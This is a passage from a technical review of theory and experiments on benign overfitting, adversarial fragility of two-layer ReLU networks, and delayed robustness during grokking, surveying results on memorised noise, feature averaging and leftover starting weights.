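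The XOR network has no such specialised neurons. A random neuron is on for about half of all inputs, so noise stored in its weights also affects test examples, much as in a linear classifier.

### When fitting wrong labels is harmless

Earlier theorems on benign overfitting used data that a linear classifier can classify well. In *Benign Overfitting without Linearity*, Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett (2022) studied two noisy clusters and proved that a two-layer network can fit the flipped labels while its test error exceeds the flip rate by at most 2·exp(−n‖μ‖⁴/(Cp)). Test labels could also be flipped, so no classifier could have a test error much below the flip rate.

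The quantity n‖μ‖⁴/p also appears in the XOR theorem, apart from a slightly different power of n. It compares the combined signal of all the examples with the random effect of their memorised noise on a new input. For the linear classifier with 100 examples, 10,000 noise dimensions and ‖μ‖ = 6, it is about 13, which is the square of 3.6, the number of standard deviations between the average test score and zero.

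Kou, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks*, showed that this quantity also determines when overfitting is harmful. Their inputs have two patches, one containing the signal, exactly +μ or −μ, and the other containing only noise. If n‖μ‖⁴ is larger than a constant times the dimension (for noise of variance 1), test error is close to the flip rate. If it is smaller than another constant times the dimension, test error is at least 10 percentage points above the flip rate, even though the network fits the training set equally well. The signal patch has only two possible values, so no function of it alone could fit both flipped and unflipped examples, and the network has to use the noise patch.

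Karhadkar and colleagues relaxed the requirement that the data be nearly orthogonal. In their setting, overfitting is benign if the signal's share of an input's squared length is at least of order 1/k, where k is the number of flipped labels. If the share is below about 1/d, where d is the input dimension, the network misclassifies at least one in eight clean test examples.

| Result | Data | Dimension needed for n examples | Training covered |
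|---|---|---|---|
| Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett | two clusters | at least about n² | any length |
| Kou and colleagues | signal patch and noise patch | at least about n² | any polynomial number of steps |
| Karhadkar and colleagues | two clusters | proportional to n | until the loss reaches zero |
| Xu and colleagues | four XOR clusters | more than n⁵ | √n steps |

Hao and Zhang (2024) proved in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* that when overfitting is benign in linear regression, the shortest weight vector that fits the data is always vulnerable to worst-case changes to the input.

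A network can also generalise on XOR clusters without fitting the flipped labels. In *Random Feature Amplification*, Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett (2023) used the same layout with a much stronger signal and stopped training early. At that point the network predicted the correct label for every training example, including those whose labels had been flipped. Accuracy on the flipped training examples would distinguish this network from one that had memorised the flips, but clean accuracy would not.

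### Longer training

The √n limit comes from the method of proof. Flipped examples could disrupt feature learning if their influence grew relative to that of clean ones. For two clusters, it is enough to show that the ratio between any two examples' influence stays below a constant, which can be done for any length of training. For XOR, Xu and colleagues had to show that the ratio stays close to 1, and could do so only up to √n steps. Nobody appears to have extended the theorem to longer training.

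Longer training would not by itself undo the memorisation. Karhadkar and colleagues cite a general result for networks of this kind. Once the logistic loss is low enough, gradient descent moves the weights towards a direction that satisfies the first-order conditions for a max-margin solution. Those conditions include fitting every training label, including the flipped ones. Late training might still reduce the weight on noise, but it could not remove that weight while the network still fits the flipped labels.

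Kou and colleagues give more direct evidence by splitting each neuron's weights into a signal part and one part for each training example's noise. The parts that fit the recorded labels never shrink during the period their theorem covers, which can be any polynomial number of steps. The ratio of signal to memorised noise stays within constant factors throughout, though the constants are unspecified, so the ratio could still improve modestly. Both results hold even without wrong labels, since the theorem allows a flip rate of zero.

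Other networks can stop relying on noise features late in training. Hu's *Toward Demystifying Grokking* describes results for networks with large starting weights and very weak weight decay. For a long time, such a network behaves like a linear model whose features are fixed by its starting weights, then switches quite suddenly to margin maximisation. One example is a "diagonal" linear network, which multiplies each input by the square of a trainable weight. Before the switch, it finds the ordinary max-margin classifier. Afterwards, it maximises the margin for a fixed sum of absolute weights, which favours using few inputs. If the correct label depends on only three inputs, the switch reduces reliance on the rest and raises clean accuracy at the same time. Robustness and generalisation would then improve together, so this is not delayed robustness as such.

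*To Grok Grokking* (2026) proves a sequence of early fitting, prolonged failure to generalise and late generalisation for linear regression with weight decay. The theorem's training data contain no wrong answers, so it does not cover what happens to wrong answers that a model has memorised.

### Wrong labels and shifted inputs

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, tested how memorised labels affect accuracy when irrelevant inputs change. Models with higher clean accuracy usually also do better on data from a shifted distribution. Sanyal and colleagues found that this relationship can reverse when models fit wrong labels and the data contain many noise features.

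Their theorem concerns a linear classifier and a random shift that affects only the noise features. If the classifier uses k of them, the shift flips a correctly classified positive example with probability at least 1 − e^(−Γ), where

Γ = k·(τγ − s/k)²/(2σ²M²).

Here τ and M are the smallest and largest sizes of the k noise weights, s is the highest clean score, σ is the spread of the shift, and γ measures how strongly the average shift opposes the weights. The result requires s ≤ τγk. Many small effects then add up to overwhelm the signal, as with the 400 noise inputs in the opening example. The shift must oppose the weights on average, so the test lies between random noise and a worst-case attack.

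In simulations with one signal feature, 299 noise features and 20% of labels flipped, more training data raised clean accuracy but lowered accuracy under the shift. A larger dataset contains more flipped examples, and the classifier used more noise features, with larger weights, to fit them. Without flipped labels, more data improved both accuracies.

The team also fine-tuned more than 400 image networks on satellite photographs, with a label-noise probability of 0.5 and an artificial link between label and geographic region. Among networks that fitted all the training labels, those with higher clean accuracy did worse on the shifted test set. Without label noise, the two accuracies rose together. They also rose together, though less closely, among networks that did not fully fit the noisy labels because of early stopping, stronger regularisation or smaller size. These experiments compare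 finished networks, so they do not show how robustness changes during training. The simulations also isolate the effect of noise features more cleanly, because region predicted the label during training and is therefore strictly a misleading signal feature, not a noise feature.

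## Theorems on robustness: networks that generalise and stay fragile

For the XOR networks, fragility is only an inference, but other theorems directly bound how far an input must move before a trained network's prediction changes. In most of these theorems, the network generalises well, yet a small change to the input causes an error.

A network can be fragile for three different reasons, which discussions of fragile networks often merge. It may have memorised the noise of individual training examples in its weights. It may have leftover weights, the random starting values on input dimensions that never vary in the training data. Or it may combine signal features badly, so that small changes to many informative directions add up to a large change in the score. Only the first two involve irrelevant inputs. A network that combines its signal features badly would stay fragile even if training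 removed every noise feature, and it could become more robust without dropping any noise.

### Memorising nearly orthogonal examples

In *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) studied a network trained on m examples in d dimensions, each of length √d, with any labels. The examples must be nearly orthogonal, with m at most about d/(3q), where q is the largest absolute inner product between two of them. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, which output max(0, z) for input z, each with a trainable bias. Gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, trains both layers without weight decay.

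A robust network for these data exists. With at least m neurons, the network can give each training example its own neuron, with a negative bias that keeps the neuron off for every other example. If no two examples have a cosine similarity above c, changing the prediction for any training example requires moving it by more than (1 − c)√d/4, a fixed fraction of its length.

Long training, however, drives a network towards satisfying the first-order conditions for a max-margin solution, and Vardi and colleagues proved that every network satisfying these conditions is fragile. If each class makes up a fixed share of the data, a single shift of length at most a constant times √(d/m) flips the predicted class of every positive example, and the opposite shift does the same for every negative one. The shift points along Σ yᵢxᵢ, the direction that a linear classifier learns in its first step. A linear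 classifier that had memorised the same examples would fail under a shift of about the same length.

A network's margin is its lowest training score relative to the size of all its weights. This margin can grow while the distance to the decision boundary shrinks, unlike in a linear classifier, where a wide margin means a large distance to the boundary.

Two networks can classify d examples that each lie along a different axis, half labelled +1 and half −1. Both give each example its own neuron. The first gives every neuron a bias of −1, while the second uses weights half as long and no biases. Both give every example a score of magnitude 1, so the second network has the wider margin because its weights are smaller. But each of its neurons is exactly at its switching point for every example but its own, so a small shift can switch on d/2 opposing neurons at once. For d = 10,000, a shift of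 length 2.8 can move the second network's score from +1 to −1, while the first withstands any shift shorter than 50.

The orthogonality condition is so strict that, in 10,000 dimensions, the theorem covers only about a dozen random examples. The experiments used up to d^1.5 examples in d dimensions, or about 32,000 in 1,000 dimensions, which is too many for a linear classifier to fit when the labels are random. A single shift much shorter than √d still flipped every example on the margin (those with scores within 10% of the lowest), which included at least 92% of the examples. Widening the network from 100 to 8,000 neurons hardly changed the length of the shift.

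These experiments used random labels, so every input direction was a noise feature, the fragility came purely from memorisation, and there was nothing to generalise. The theorem concerns only changes to training examples.

If the theorem carries over to the XOR networks, training them to the limit would leave every training example vulnerable to a short shift made up almost entirely of noise. The conditions that Xu and colleagues impose on their data make the examples even closer to orthogonal than Vardi and colleagues require. Under those conditions, Σ yᵢxᵢ is almost entirely noise, because opposite clusters with the same label nearly cancel. Noise makes up about 97% of its squared length even in the XOR experiments, which do not meet the conditions. The theorem does not strictly apply, because Xu and colleagues trained only the first layer and their inputs vary slightly in length.

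### Blending cluster centres

In *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, Frei and colleagues proved a similar result for new test examples. Their data form k clusters, and all the examples in a cluster share a label. The cluster centres have length √d and are nearly perpendicular, and the noise in each dimension has a standard deviation σ of at most 1. The training set must contain somewhat more than k examples and can contain many more than d. The network and training method are the same as before.

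With high probability, every direction to which training can converge gives a network that classifies almost all new examples correctly. Yet shifting the input by a length of at most a constant times √(d/k) flips the predicted class for almost all of these examples. A hand-built network with one neuron per cluster also classifies them correctly, and its predictions stay correct under any input shift of length up to √d/8.

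The harmful shift is a combination of cluster centres, so it consists entirely of signal. Each input contains only one centre, but the trained network responds to all k. Suppose that moving the input by one full centre changes the score by 1. Moving it by 1/k of every centre, each in the harmful direction, then changes the score by 1/k per centre, or 1 in total, while the shift has length only √(d/k).

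The trained network remains fragile even when the noise is reduced. When σ is 1/√d, each cluster is a tight ball of radius about 1. A nearest-neighbour classifier then withstands shifts of order √d, but the trained network still fails at shifts of order √(d/k).

The theorem's conditions require sizes far from practical ones. With σ = 1 and exactly perpendicular centres, ten clusters need about 51 million dimensions. With σ = 1/√d, 10,000 dimensions are enough for 26 clusters. The theorem also does not specify the constant in the harmful shift. Even if the constant were 1, √(d/k) would be less than √d/8 only with more than 64 clusters.

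Both theorems describe the limit of infinite training. In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) instead followed the weights from the start of training, using similar data with exactly perpendicular cluster centres and σ = 1. They fixed the output weights and trained the rest. After about 1/η steps, where η is the step size, the weights of every positive neuron are close to a multiple of the sum of all the positive cluster centres, and the same holds for negative neurons and negative centres. They call this feature averaging, and it lasts at least until a time that grows exponentially with roughly √k. Throughout this period, clean accuracy is nearly perfect, but accuracy under the worst shift of length 2(1 + c)√(d/k) is nearly zero, where c bounds the ratio between the numbers of clusters in the two classes.

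The proof also quantifies the noise in these neurons by splitting each neuron's weights into one part for each cluster centre and one for each training example's noise. For n training examples, the centre parts grow as log(ηt) and the noise parts grow as (k/n)·log(ηt). Their ratio stays constant, so training longer within this period does not reduce the network's relative reliance on noise.

The network's reliance on noise is small to begin with. These growth rates imply that a harmful shift confined to the noise would have to be about √(n/k) times as long as one along the centres. In the team's synthetic experiment, with 10 clusters, 1,000 examples and 3,072 dimensions, that means a length of about 175 in the noise and 17.5 along the centres, while the natural noise in an example has length 55. The network is therefore fragile even though it hardly uses noise. The theorem formally requires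 the dimension to grow at least as fast as k¹⁰, which is ten billion for ten clusters, but the blending appeared in this much smaller experiment within 100 steps.

### Finer labels

Feature averaging depends on the labels, because two class labels don't require the network to distinguish clusters within a class. Li and colleagues also trained a network to predict which cluster each input came from, and added up the predicted probabilities for the clusters in each class. They proved that each neuron then aligns with a single cluster centre and that the resulting two-class predictions are robust to shifts of order √d. This is the best possible order, because the centres are only √(2d) apart.

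Finer labels alone do not guarantee robustness. Li and colleagues constructed another network in which every output still combines the cluster centres of its class. It predicts the clusters almost perfectly but is fragile. However, gradient descent does not produce this network.

They tested the idea on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. For each dataset, they trained one network to tell the first five classes from the last five. They trained another on all ten classes and then merged its outputs into the same two groups. The network trained on ten classes withstood PGD attacks better on both datasets, and so did its counterpart on the synthetic clusters.

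To inspect the weights, the team trained small two-layer networks on CIFAR-10 features from CLIP, a pretrained image model. Neurons in the networks trained with two labels blended the classes grouped under each label, while neurons in those trained with ten labels separated the classes. The team did not inspect the weights of the larger image networks, so finer labels may have helped those networks for other reasons. Still, these results show that robustness to PGD can improve without any change in the noise.

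### An activation function that ignores weak matches

Changing the neurons can also change the outcome. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, replaced the ReLU with

[max(0, w·x)]^p / ‖w‖^(p−1),

where w is the neuron's weight vector and p = 1 gives the ordinary ReLU. For an input of length 1, this multiplies the ordinary output by the cosine of the angle between w and x, raised to the power p − 1. A neuron therefore responds much less to inputs that only partly match its weights.

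The data form K clusters with little noise, and the cluster centres are perpendicular and have length 1. A ReLU network that averages the centres fails when an input shifts by about 1/√K, which is 0.32 for 10 clusters and 0.1 for 100. With p of at least 2, a network that has separate neurons for each centre withstands shifts of up to about 0.71, half the distance between two centres.

An example with 100 clusters, 50 in each class, shows why. A shift of length 0.1, spread evenly over all the centres, changes the input's component along each centre by 0.01. In the averaging network, the correct side's response falls from 1 to 0.5 and the opposing side's rises from 0 to 0.5, so the two sides tie. With separate neurons and p = 3, the correct response falls only to 0.99³ ≈ 0.97, and the 50 opposing responses add up to only 50 × 0.01³ = 0.00005.

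Giving each centre its own neuron does not by itself make a network robust. With ordinary ReLUs and no biases, such a network would still fail at a distance of 0.14. Every robust network described so far also suppresses weak matches. The hand-built networks use negative biases, Min and Vidal's use powers, and the cluster-label networks use the softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities and favours the largest.

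Min and Vidal proved these distances for networks they constructed by hand. They conjectured that training from small initial weights finds the averaging network when p = 1 and the separated one when p is at least 3 but not too large. Li and colleagues have since proved the p = 1 part for networks with fixed output weights. For larger p, Min and Vidal give a preliminary analysis and report experiments on real datasets, where shallow networks with the new activation were much more robust than ReLU networks. A later proof, cited in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (2026), also points to robust outcomes. The paper is titled *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs*, where GMMs are mixtures of Gaussian clusters like these. Gradient descent therefore need not produce a fragile network, even on data where ordinary ReLU networks are fragile.

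### Many weak features against a few strong ones

Besides averaging, a network can use signal badly by relying on weak signal features when strong ones are available. Li and Li (2025), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, modelled an image as a set of patches. A few patches contain a strong feature of the class, such as a cat's ear. The many others contain a weak feature, such as fur texture, that is about as large as the noise around it. Both features indicate the correct label, so neither is a noise feature.

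They trained a two-layer convolutional network, which applies the same weights to every patch. Its activation function is a smoothed ReLU that grows with the cube of its input when the input is small. Early in training, the network's weight A on the strong feature and its weight B on the weak one grow at rates proportional to

A²·Σα³ and B²·Σβ³,

where α and β are the strengths of the two features and the sums run over the patches that contain them. Because each rate depends on the square of the weight itself, a small advantage soon becomes decisive. If the weak features have the larger sum, B takes off first. The network then fits the training labels, the gradient almost vanishes, and A stays small.

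The resulting network has nearly perfect clean accuracy and almost no accuracy under attack. The attack can change each input value by about the size of the weak features, which is enough to replace one class's weak features with another's. A network that used only the strong features would withstand this attack.

In a simulation with one patch of strength 2 and 15 patches of strength 1, the two sums are 8 and 15. The weak features dominated throughout 1,000 passes through the data, with no late switch to the strong one. The outcome depends on the balance between the sums, so a single patch of strength 3, with a sum of 27, should have the advantage. A cubic response also does not guarantee robustness, although it helps in Min and Vidal's networks, where all the clusters are equally strong.

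Li and Li looked for the same pattern in MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They made one set of images to reproduce the internal responses of a normally trained network, and another to reproduce those of a network trained on adversarial examples. During normal training, new networks became accurate mainly on the first set. This is weaker evidence than the theorem, because images built from one normally trained network's responses are likely to be easier for another such network to classify.

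### Leftover starting weights

Leftover weights are the simplest of the three causes because training does not create them. Melamed and colleagues measured how sensitive these weights make a two-layer ReLU network with d inputs, ℓ of which are unused after a suitable rotation. They initialised each first-layer weight randomly with variance 1/d and trained only that layer.

If a fraction a of the neurons is active on an input, and ℓ of the d input directions are unused by the data, the gradient of the score in the unused directions has a length between √(aℓ/(2d)) and √(2aℓ/d), with high probability. Reducing MNIST to its 86 main directions leaves 698 of 784 unused, so with half the neurons active, the gradient's length is between 0.47 and 0.94. If the gradient stayed constant, a shift of length 5 to 11 in the unused directions would cancel a score of 5. For comparison, an input whose 784 numbers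 are each about 1 has length 28.

A large gradient does not prove that the prediction flips, since neurons can switch on or off along the way. A separate theorem does prove it, with a shift of length at most

8√2·|f(x)|·(m/k′)·√(d/ℓ),

where m is now the number of neurons and k′ counts the active ones that oppose the current prediction. The theorem restricts the width severely. It requires ℓ to be at least 32(m − 1)·log(m²d), which allows no more than three neurons in the MNIST example. The bound is also loose at this size. If a quarter of the neurons are active and opposing, it comes to 48 times the score, so even a score of 1 gives a bound longer than the input itself. Melamed and colleagues regard the width condition as a limitation of their proof technique.

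Their experiments used wider and deeper networks. In one, they projected MNIST onto 32 directions, trained three-layer networks with different scales of starting weights in the first layer, and measured how far PGD had to move an image to change its predicted label. Smaller starting weights made the networks more robust to attacks outside the data subspace and to unrestricted attacks, but had almost no effect on robustness to attacks within the subspace. Removing leftover weights, by starting with smaller weights or by using weight decay, therefore does not remove the other causes of fragility.

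As in the linear case, longer training can slowly reduce the effect of leftover weights as the scores grow. But Melamed and colleagues estimate that training effectively stops once the lowest training score reaches about (log d)², which limits this reduction.

### Telling the causes apart

The harmful direction depends on something different in each case.

| Result | Data | Harmful change | What a robust network withstands | What determines the harmful direction |
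|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vardi and colleagues | m nearly orthogonal examples | order √(d/m), for training examples | order √d | the training examples |
| Frei and colleagues | k nearly perpendicular clusters | order √(d/k) | √d/8 | the cluster centres |
| Li and colleagues | k perpendicular clusters | 2(1 + c)√(d/k) | order √d | the cluster centres |
| Li and Li | patches with strong or weak features | about the size of a weak feature, for each input number | the same change | the weak features |
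| Melamed and colleagues | a subspace that leaves a fixed share of dimensions unused | order of the score | order √d, with smaller starting weights | the starting weights |

This suggests a test that does not require knowing which inputs are noise. Researchers could find a single shift that flips one network's predictions on many inputs, then apply it to other networks. A shift that exploits badly combined signal should also work on networks trained on fresh examples from the same distribution. One that exploits memorised noise should work on networks trained on the same examples but fail on those trained on fresh ones. One that exploits leftover weights should fail on any network that started from different random weights. Real networks may have all three weaknesses, so the test could at best show how much each contributes.

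### What the limit theorems leave open

The theorems of Vardi and colleagues and of Frei and colleagues are the strongest evidence here against delayed robustness, because they hold for any width and any starting weights. In their settings, plain training does not end at a network with robustness of order √d, however long it runs. The theorems still allow a modest late gain in robustness, because their bounds hold only up to constant factors. The harmful shift could double late in training, for example, as it does for the linear classifier with 10,000 examples.

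They also don't show when the network gets close to the limit. As Li and colleagues point out, convergence can be as slow as 1/log t, and practitioners may stop training long before then. Their own theorem shows that fragility sets in early, but it covers only a finite period and a network with fixed output weights. None of these theorems covers the time between that period and the limit, so a temporary gain in robustness remains possible, although nothing in the proofs suggests one.

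The limit theorems apply to two-layer ReLU networks trained without weight decay. Weight decay stops the weights from growing indefinitely, so the argument that leads to the max-margin conditions does not apply without modification.

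## Experiments with known signal and noise inputs

Experiments on artificial data can examine the part of training that the theorems do not cover. The experimenter knows which inputs carry signal and can change only the noise inputs.

### The ideal experiment

In a decisive experiment, researchers would train a network on two or four Gaussian clusters and continue far past the point where clean accuracy levels off. The theory predicts changes in proportion to log t, so they would save copies of the network at, for example, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 steps. They would then test each copy on inputs in which they had changed only the noise dimensions.

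| Change to the noise dimensions | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Redraw the noise in training examples | how much of their score comes from memorised noise |
| Amplify the noise in test examples | the combined strength of all the noise weights |
| Set the noise to zero | whether the signal features are sufficient on their own |
| Find the worst shift built from the training examples' noise | mainly memorised noise |
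| Find the worst shift at right angles to every training example | leftover starting weights |

The last two rows separate two causes of fragility that a single attack would mix together. This separation requires more dimensions than examples. It works with plain gradient descent but not with Adam, which can move weights in directions that no training example contains.

The experiment should vary the number of examples per noise dimension, the strength of weight decay and the fraction of flipped labels. Batch size may matter too. *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) cites work by Beneventano and colleagues that links the randomness of small training batches to weaker dependence on irrelevant inputs.

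No published study appears to have done all of this, and neither does any post on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, where AI safety researchers discuss informal results. Several studies have done parts of it, and one has followed robustness to noise over time.

### XOR clusters with 39,998 noise inputs

Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *GrokAlign*, come closest to the ideal. They used the XOR task from *Let Me Grok for You*, in which each input has 40,000 numbers. The first two are the signal. Each is +1 or −1, and their product is the label. The rest are noise, each randomly +0.05 or −0.05. Each noise input is small, but together they have a Euclidean length of 10, compared with 1.4 for the two signal inputs.

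The team trained a two-layer network with 2,048 neurons on 400 examples for 1,000 steps, using full-batch gradient descent, a squared-error loss and weight decay. During training, they measured accuracy on test examples after adding Gaussian noise of several strengths to the 39,998 noise inputs. The network first memorised the training set, then generalised, and only later became robust to the added noise. Robustness came much sooner when the team added GrokAlign, a penalty on how strongly the score responds to changes in the input.

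Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues (2026) repeated the task in a follow-up, *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data*, using ten random initialisations and adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, four times the original level. All ten networks met the paper's definition of grokked, after an average of 148 steps without the penalty and 97 with it.

Both papers explain the late gain through the gradient of the score, which points in the input direction where a small change has the largest effect. Walker and colleagues proved that if the network is linear around an input x and has no constant term, the shortest change that flips the prediction is longest when the gradient points along x. They tracked alignment, the cosine similarity between the gradient and a training example. It rose while the network generalised, levelled off briefly, and rose again as the network became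 robust. They suggest that the gradient grows early in training, which holds alignment back, and that weight decay shrinks the gradient only later.

The follow-up adds a reason why the training loss alone may not produce alignment. Any part of the gradient at right angles to a training example does not affect that example's score, so removing it does not reduce the loss on that example. Weight decay or an explicit penalty has to remove that part.

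However, a network can have an aligned gradient without ignoring the noise. In this task, noise makes up 98% of the squared length of every input, so a gradient that pointed exactly along a training example would be almost entirely noise. A network that ignored the noise could have an alignment of at most √2/√102, or 0.14. A higher alignment at a training example would show that the network still uses that example's noise. The second rise in alignment could therefore mean that the network was memorising in a more robust way, like the hand-built networks that give each training example its own neuron.

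### What the random test can detect

A rough calculation shows how much noise could remain after the network passes this test. Suppose that one neuron handles each of the four clusters, so it serves about 100 training examples. The squared length of the signal is 2 and that of the noise is 100. For a linear classifier, the noise share of the training margin was (p/n)/(μ² + p/n). The corresponding share here is

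(100/100)/(2 + 100/100) = 1/3.

Among networks with one neuron per cluster that give every training example the same score, the weights are smallest when a third of that score comes from noise. Weight decay would therefore push such a network towards this share, but not below it.

The random test would not detect that third. If training examples have a score of 1, the signal supplies 0.67, while added noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 changes the neuron's output by only about 0.07, so accuracy under the noise would be essentially perfect.

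Larger noise shares do affect the test result. If noise supplied 80% of the training score, clean accuracy would still be about 99.8%, but accuracy under the added noise would be about 67%. A decline in the noise share from 80% to 33% would therefore produce the same pattern that Walker and colleagues observed, even though the network would still be using noise at the end.

A worst-case search confined to the noise inputs would detect the network's remaining dependence on them. In this simplified network, with a noise share of one third, a shift of length 1.15 in those inputs would change the prediction, whereas the natural noise has length 10. The network is still fairly robust by the standards of the task, since an attacker who could change the signal would need a shift of length 1. More data would reduce the noise share further, to about 5% with 4,000 examples according to the same formula.

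The late gain in robustness could also come from the decay of the starting weights. The 400 training examples span at most 400 of the 39,998 noise directions, so about 99% of a random perturbation falls in directions where the network has only its starting weights. With a learning rate of 0.1 and weight decay of 0.1, those weights shrink by about 1% per step, so they halve every 69 steps and are close to zero after 1,000. A network could therefore become more robust over this period without forgetting any training example.

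Every XOR run in the two papers used weight decay, and none included a worst-case search, so their results cannot distinguish between these explanations. Testing the networks against the worst input shift that can be built from the training examples' noise would distinguish between them, and so would a run without weight decay.

In *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons*, Leon (2026) used a version closer to the task of Xu and colleagues, with the same number of dimensions and share of flipped labels. Leon tested seven mechanisms borrowed from neuroscience. The most helpful was homeostasis, which raises the firing threshold of neurons that are active too often and lowers it for those active too rarely. Leon measured how selectively the neurons responded to the four clusters, but selective neurons may still contain memorised noise. In the calculation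 above, each neuron responds to a single cluster and still gets a third of its score from noise. Leon could also have applied the noise tests to the same networks.

### Parity with distractor bits

Networks trained on parity tasks stop using their noise inputs, and researchers can see this in the weights. Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, trained a network with one hidden layer on a fixed set of 1,200 sequences of 30 binary digits. The label is 1 if the first three digits contain an odd number of 1s, and the other 27 digits are noise.

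While the network memorised, it had many large weights spread across all thirty inputs, and its test accuracy was no better than chance. Test accuracy then rose sharply to 100%, and the weights on the distractors fell to nearly zero. The training loss rose slightly just before this, because smaller weights fitted the training labels less well.

The network's weights changed more gradually than its accuracy did. Most moved smoothly from their memorising values to their generalising ones, and accuracy jumped when weight decay removed the last of the distractor weights. The network therefore became robust at the same time as it generalised, and by then it relied little on noise.

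The type of weight decay may have contributed to this. Pearce and colleagues used an L1 penalty, on the sum of the absolute weights. It pulls equally on every nonzero weight, so it can bring a small distractor weight to zero. The more common L2 penalty, on the sum of squares, pulls less as a weight gets smaller. In this task, L2 produced many small weights and redundant neurons. A network trained with L2 might reach full clean accuracy while it still has small distractor weights and lose them later, which would be delayed robustness. Tracking those weights past generalisation would show whether this happens.

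The task also permits an exact worst-case test, because there are only about 1.07 billion possible sequences and a computer could run a network this small on all of them. For each of the eight settings of the signal digits, the test would show whether any of the 134 million settings of the distractors causes an error. A gradient attack could not rule out such errors with certainty. The share of failing sequences could keep falling after accuracy on an ordinary test set had reached 100%.

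Pearce and colleagues trained more than a thousand networks on this task with different settings. With too little weight decay, the networks never stopped memorising. With more, they memorised first and generalised later. With still more, training and test loss fell together, and with too much, the networks learned nothing. The team also found a small network, trained without weight decay on modular addition, that began to generalise and then switched to memorising. A gain in robustness might also be temporary, so experiments should continue for some time after it appears.

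Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, studied which neurons are responsible for grokking in sparse parity, a task where a few of many input bits determine the label. As Leon summarises their findings, a large, dense group of neurons controls the output before grokking, fitting the training data but generalising poorly. Around the transition, a much smaller group grows quickly while most other neurons decay. The small group alone can then reproduce the whole network's predictions. The network loses its memorised noise mainly because the neurons that store it decay. This has no obvious counterpart in the XOR networks, where the neurons that learn the signal also store noise.

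Noise inputs may even cause grokking on some tasks. Miller and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, induced grokking on algorithmic datasets by adding uninformative input dimensions, which gave the models something to memorise. Their result concerns clean accuracy, not robustness.

### When noise interferes with learning

Noise inputs can do lasting damage to a network even if researchers remove them after training. Zhang and Liu demonstrated this with networks that had one hidden layer and 3,124 inputs. In one of their tasks, the label depends on combinations of one to four hidden signs, and many of the inputs are irrelevant. On the hardest of the task's four stages of difficulty, the networks performed at chance, with between 49.9% and 50.5% accuracy under all 20 optimiser settings they tried.

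They then froze the first-layer weights on the irrelevant inputs at their random starting values. The noise still entered the network during training and testing, but those weights could no longer adapt to it. Accuracy on the hardest stage rose to 70.6% with momentum gradient descent, 68.5% with Adam and 69.0% with Muon, a newer optimiser.

Setting the same inputs to zero after ordinary training left accuracy near chance. The errors therefore arose because the network adapted to the noise during training and failed to learn a usable rule, not because the test inputs were noisy. In the ideal experiment, too, a network might fail with its noise inputs set to zero because it never learned the signal. Zhang and Liu add that the hidden neurons may contain information about the signal that the output layer does not use. Retraining only the output layer would test this.

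They also calculate how much accidental correlation a network can use. For n examples with d independent background inputs of variance σ², the average squared size of this correlation is dσ²/n, which also determined the noise share of the linear classifier.

In another task, the label is the product of two hidden signs. One of three pairs of signs applies in each example, and the rarest pair applies in 10% of examples. Freezing the weights on background inputs considerably raised accuracy on these rare examples.

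| Optimiser | Ordinary training | Background weights frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Momentum gradient descent | 55.6% | 84.9% |
| Adam | 56.0% | 88.6% |
| Muon | 67.6% | 84.4% |

Muon's lead of 12 percentage points over momentum gradient descent disappeared. Zhang and Liu chose learning rates and checkpoints separately for each condition, so different settings may explain part of the gains, although an earlier experiment with fixed settings serves as a check. They report results at the selected checkpoints, so the study does not show whether longer ordinary training would have recovered the lost accuracy.

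Noise does not explain every failure. A third task also included misleading inputs, which predicted the label only during training. Accuracy on its hardest stage stayed near chance even after the researchers removed every irrelevant and misleading input. Networks trained on parity without extra noise inputs also performed near chance when the label depended on 13 or more signs, although an ideal classifier would have been more than 90% accurate.

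### Images with irrelevant regions

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested whether image networks rely on irrelevant inputs. Each image in their BlockMNIST dataset has two blocks, one containing a handwritten digit that determines the label and the other containing a pattern unrelated to the label. The digit appears at the top of some images and at the bottom of others. The gradient with respect to the input highlighted both blocks in normally trained networks but was concentrated on the digit in adversarially trained ones.

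The digit can appear in either block, so the network has to respond to digit shapes in both. Its sensitivity to the irrelevant block may come from signal features that it needs for other images, rather than from reliance on noise. Shah and colleagues call this effect feature leakage. When they always placed the digit at the top, the gradient no longer highlighted the irrelevant block. The BlockMNIST results are therefore stronger evidence of badly combined signal features than of memorised noise. The experiments also compare networks after training and do not follow them over time.

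A 2026 blog post, *Grokking in loss doesn't necessarily imply grokking in accuracy*, shows loss and accuracy curves over training for images with known noise. Each 28 × 28 image has a smooth bright spot, whose position depends on which of ten classes the image belongs to, and random noise in every pixel. A small convolutional network was trained on 512 images with Adam and no weight decay. With noise of 0 or 0.15 per pixel, the test loss improved clearly later than the training loss, but test accuracy showed little or no delay. With noise of 0.3, the network never generalised perfectly.

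After accuracy has levelled off, test loss can keep falling because all the scores grow in proportion, which leaves the predictions just as easy to flip. A late fall in test loss therefore does not by itself show delayed robustness. The runs lasted only 100 steps and included no test with altered noise. Repeating them for longer, and testing networks trained with noise of 0.15 on noise of 0.3, would approximate the ideal experiment with little computation.

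### Training on noisy signal

In the experiments described so far, the noise and the signal occupy separate inputs, or at least separate regions. Other researchers have corrupted the signal inputs themselves during training and tested whether the network could still recover the true rule.

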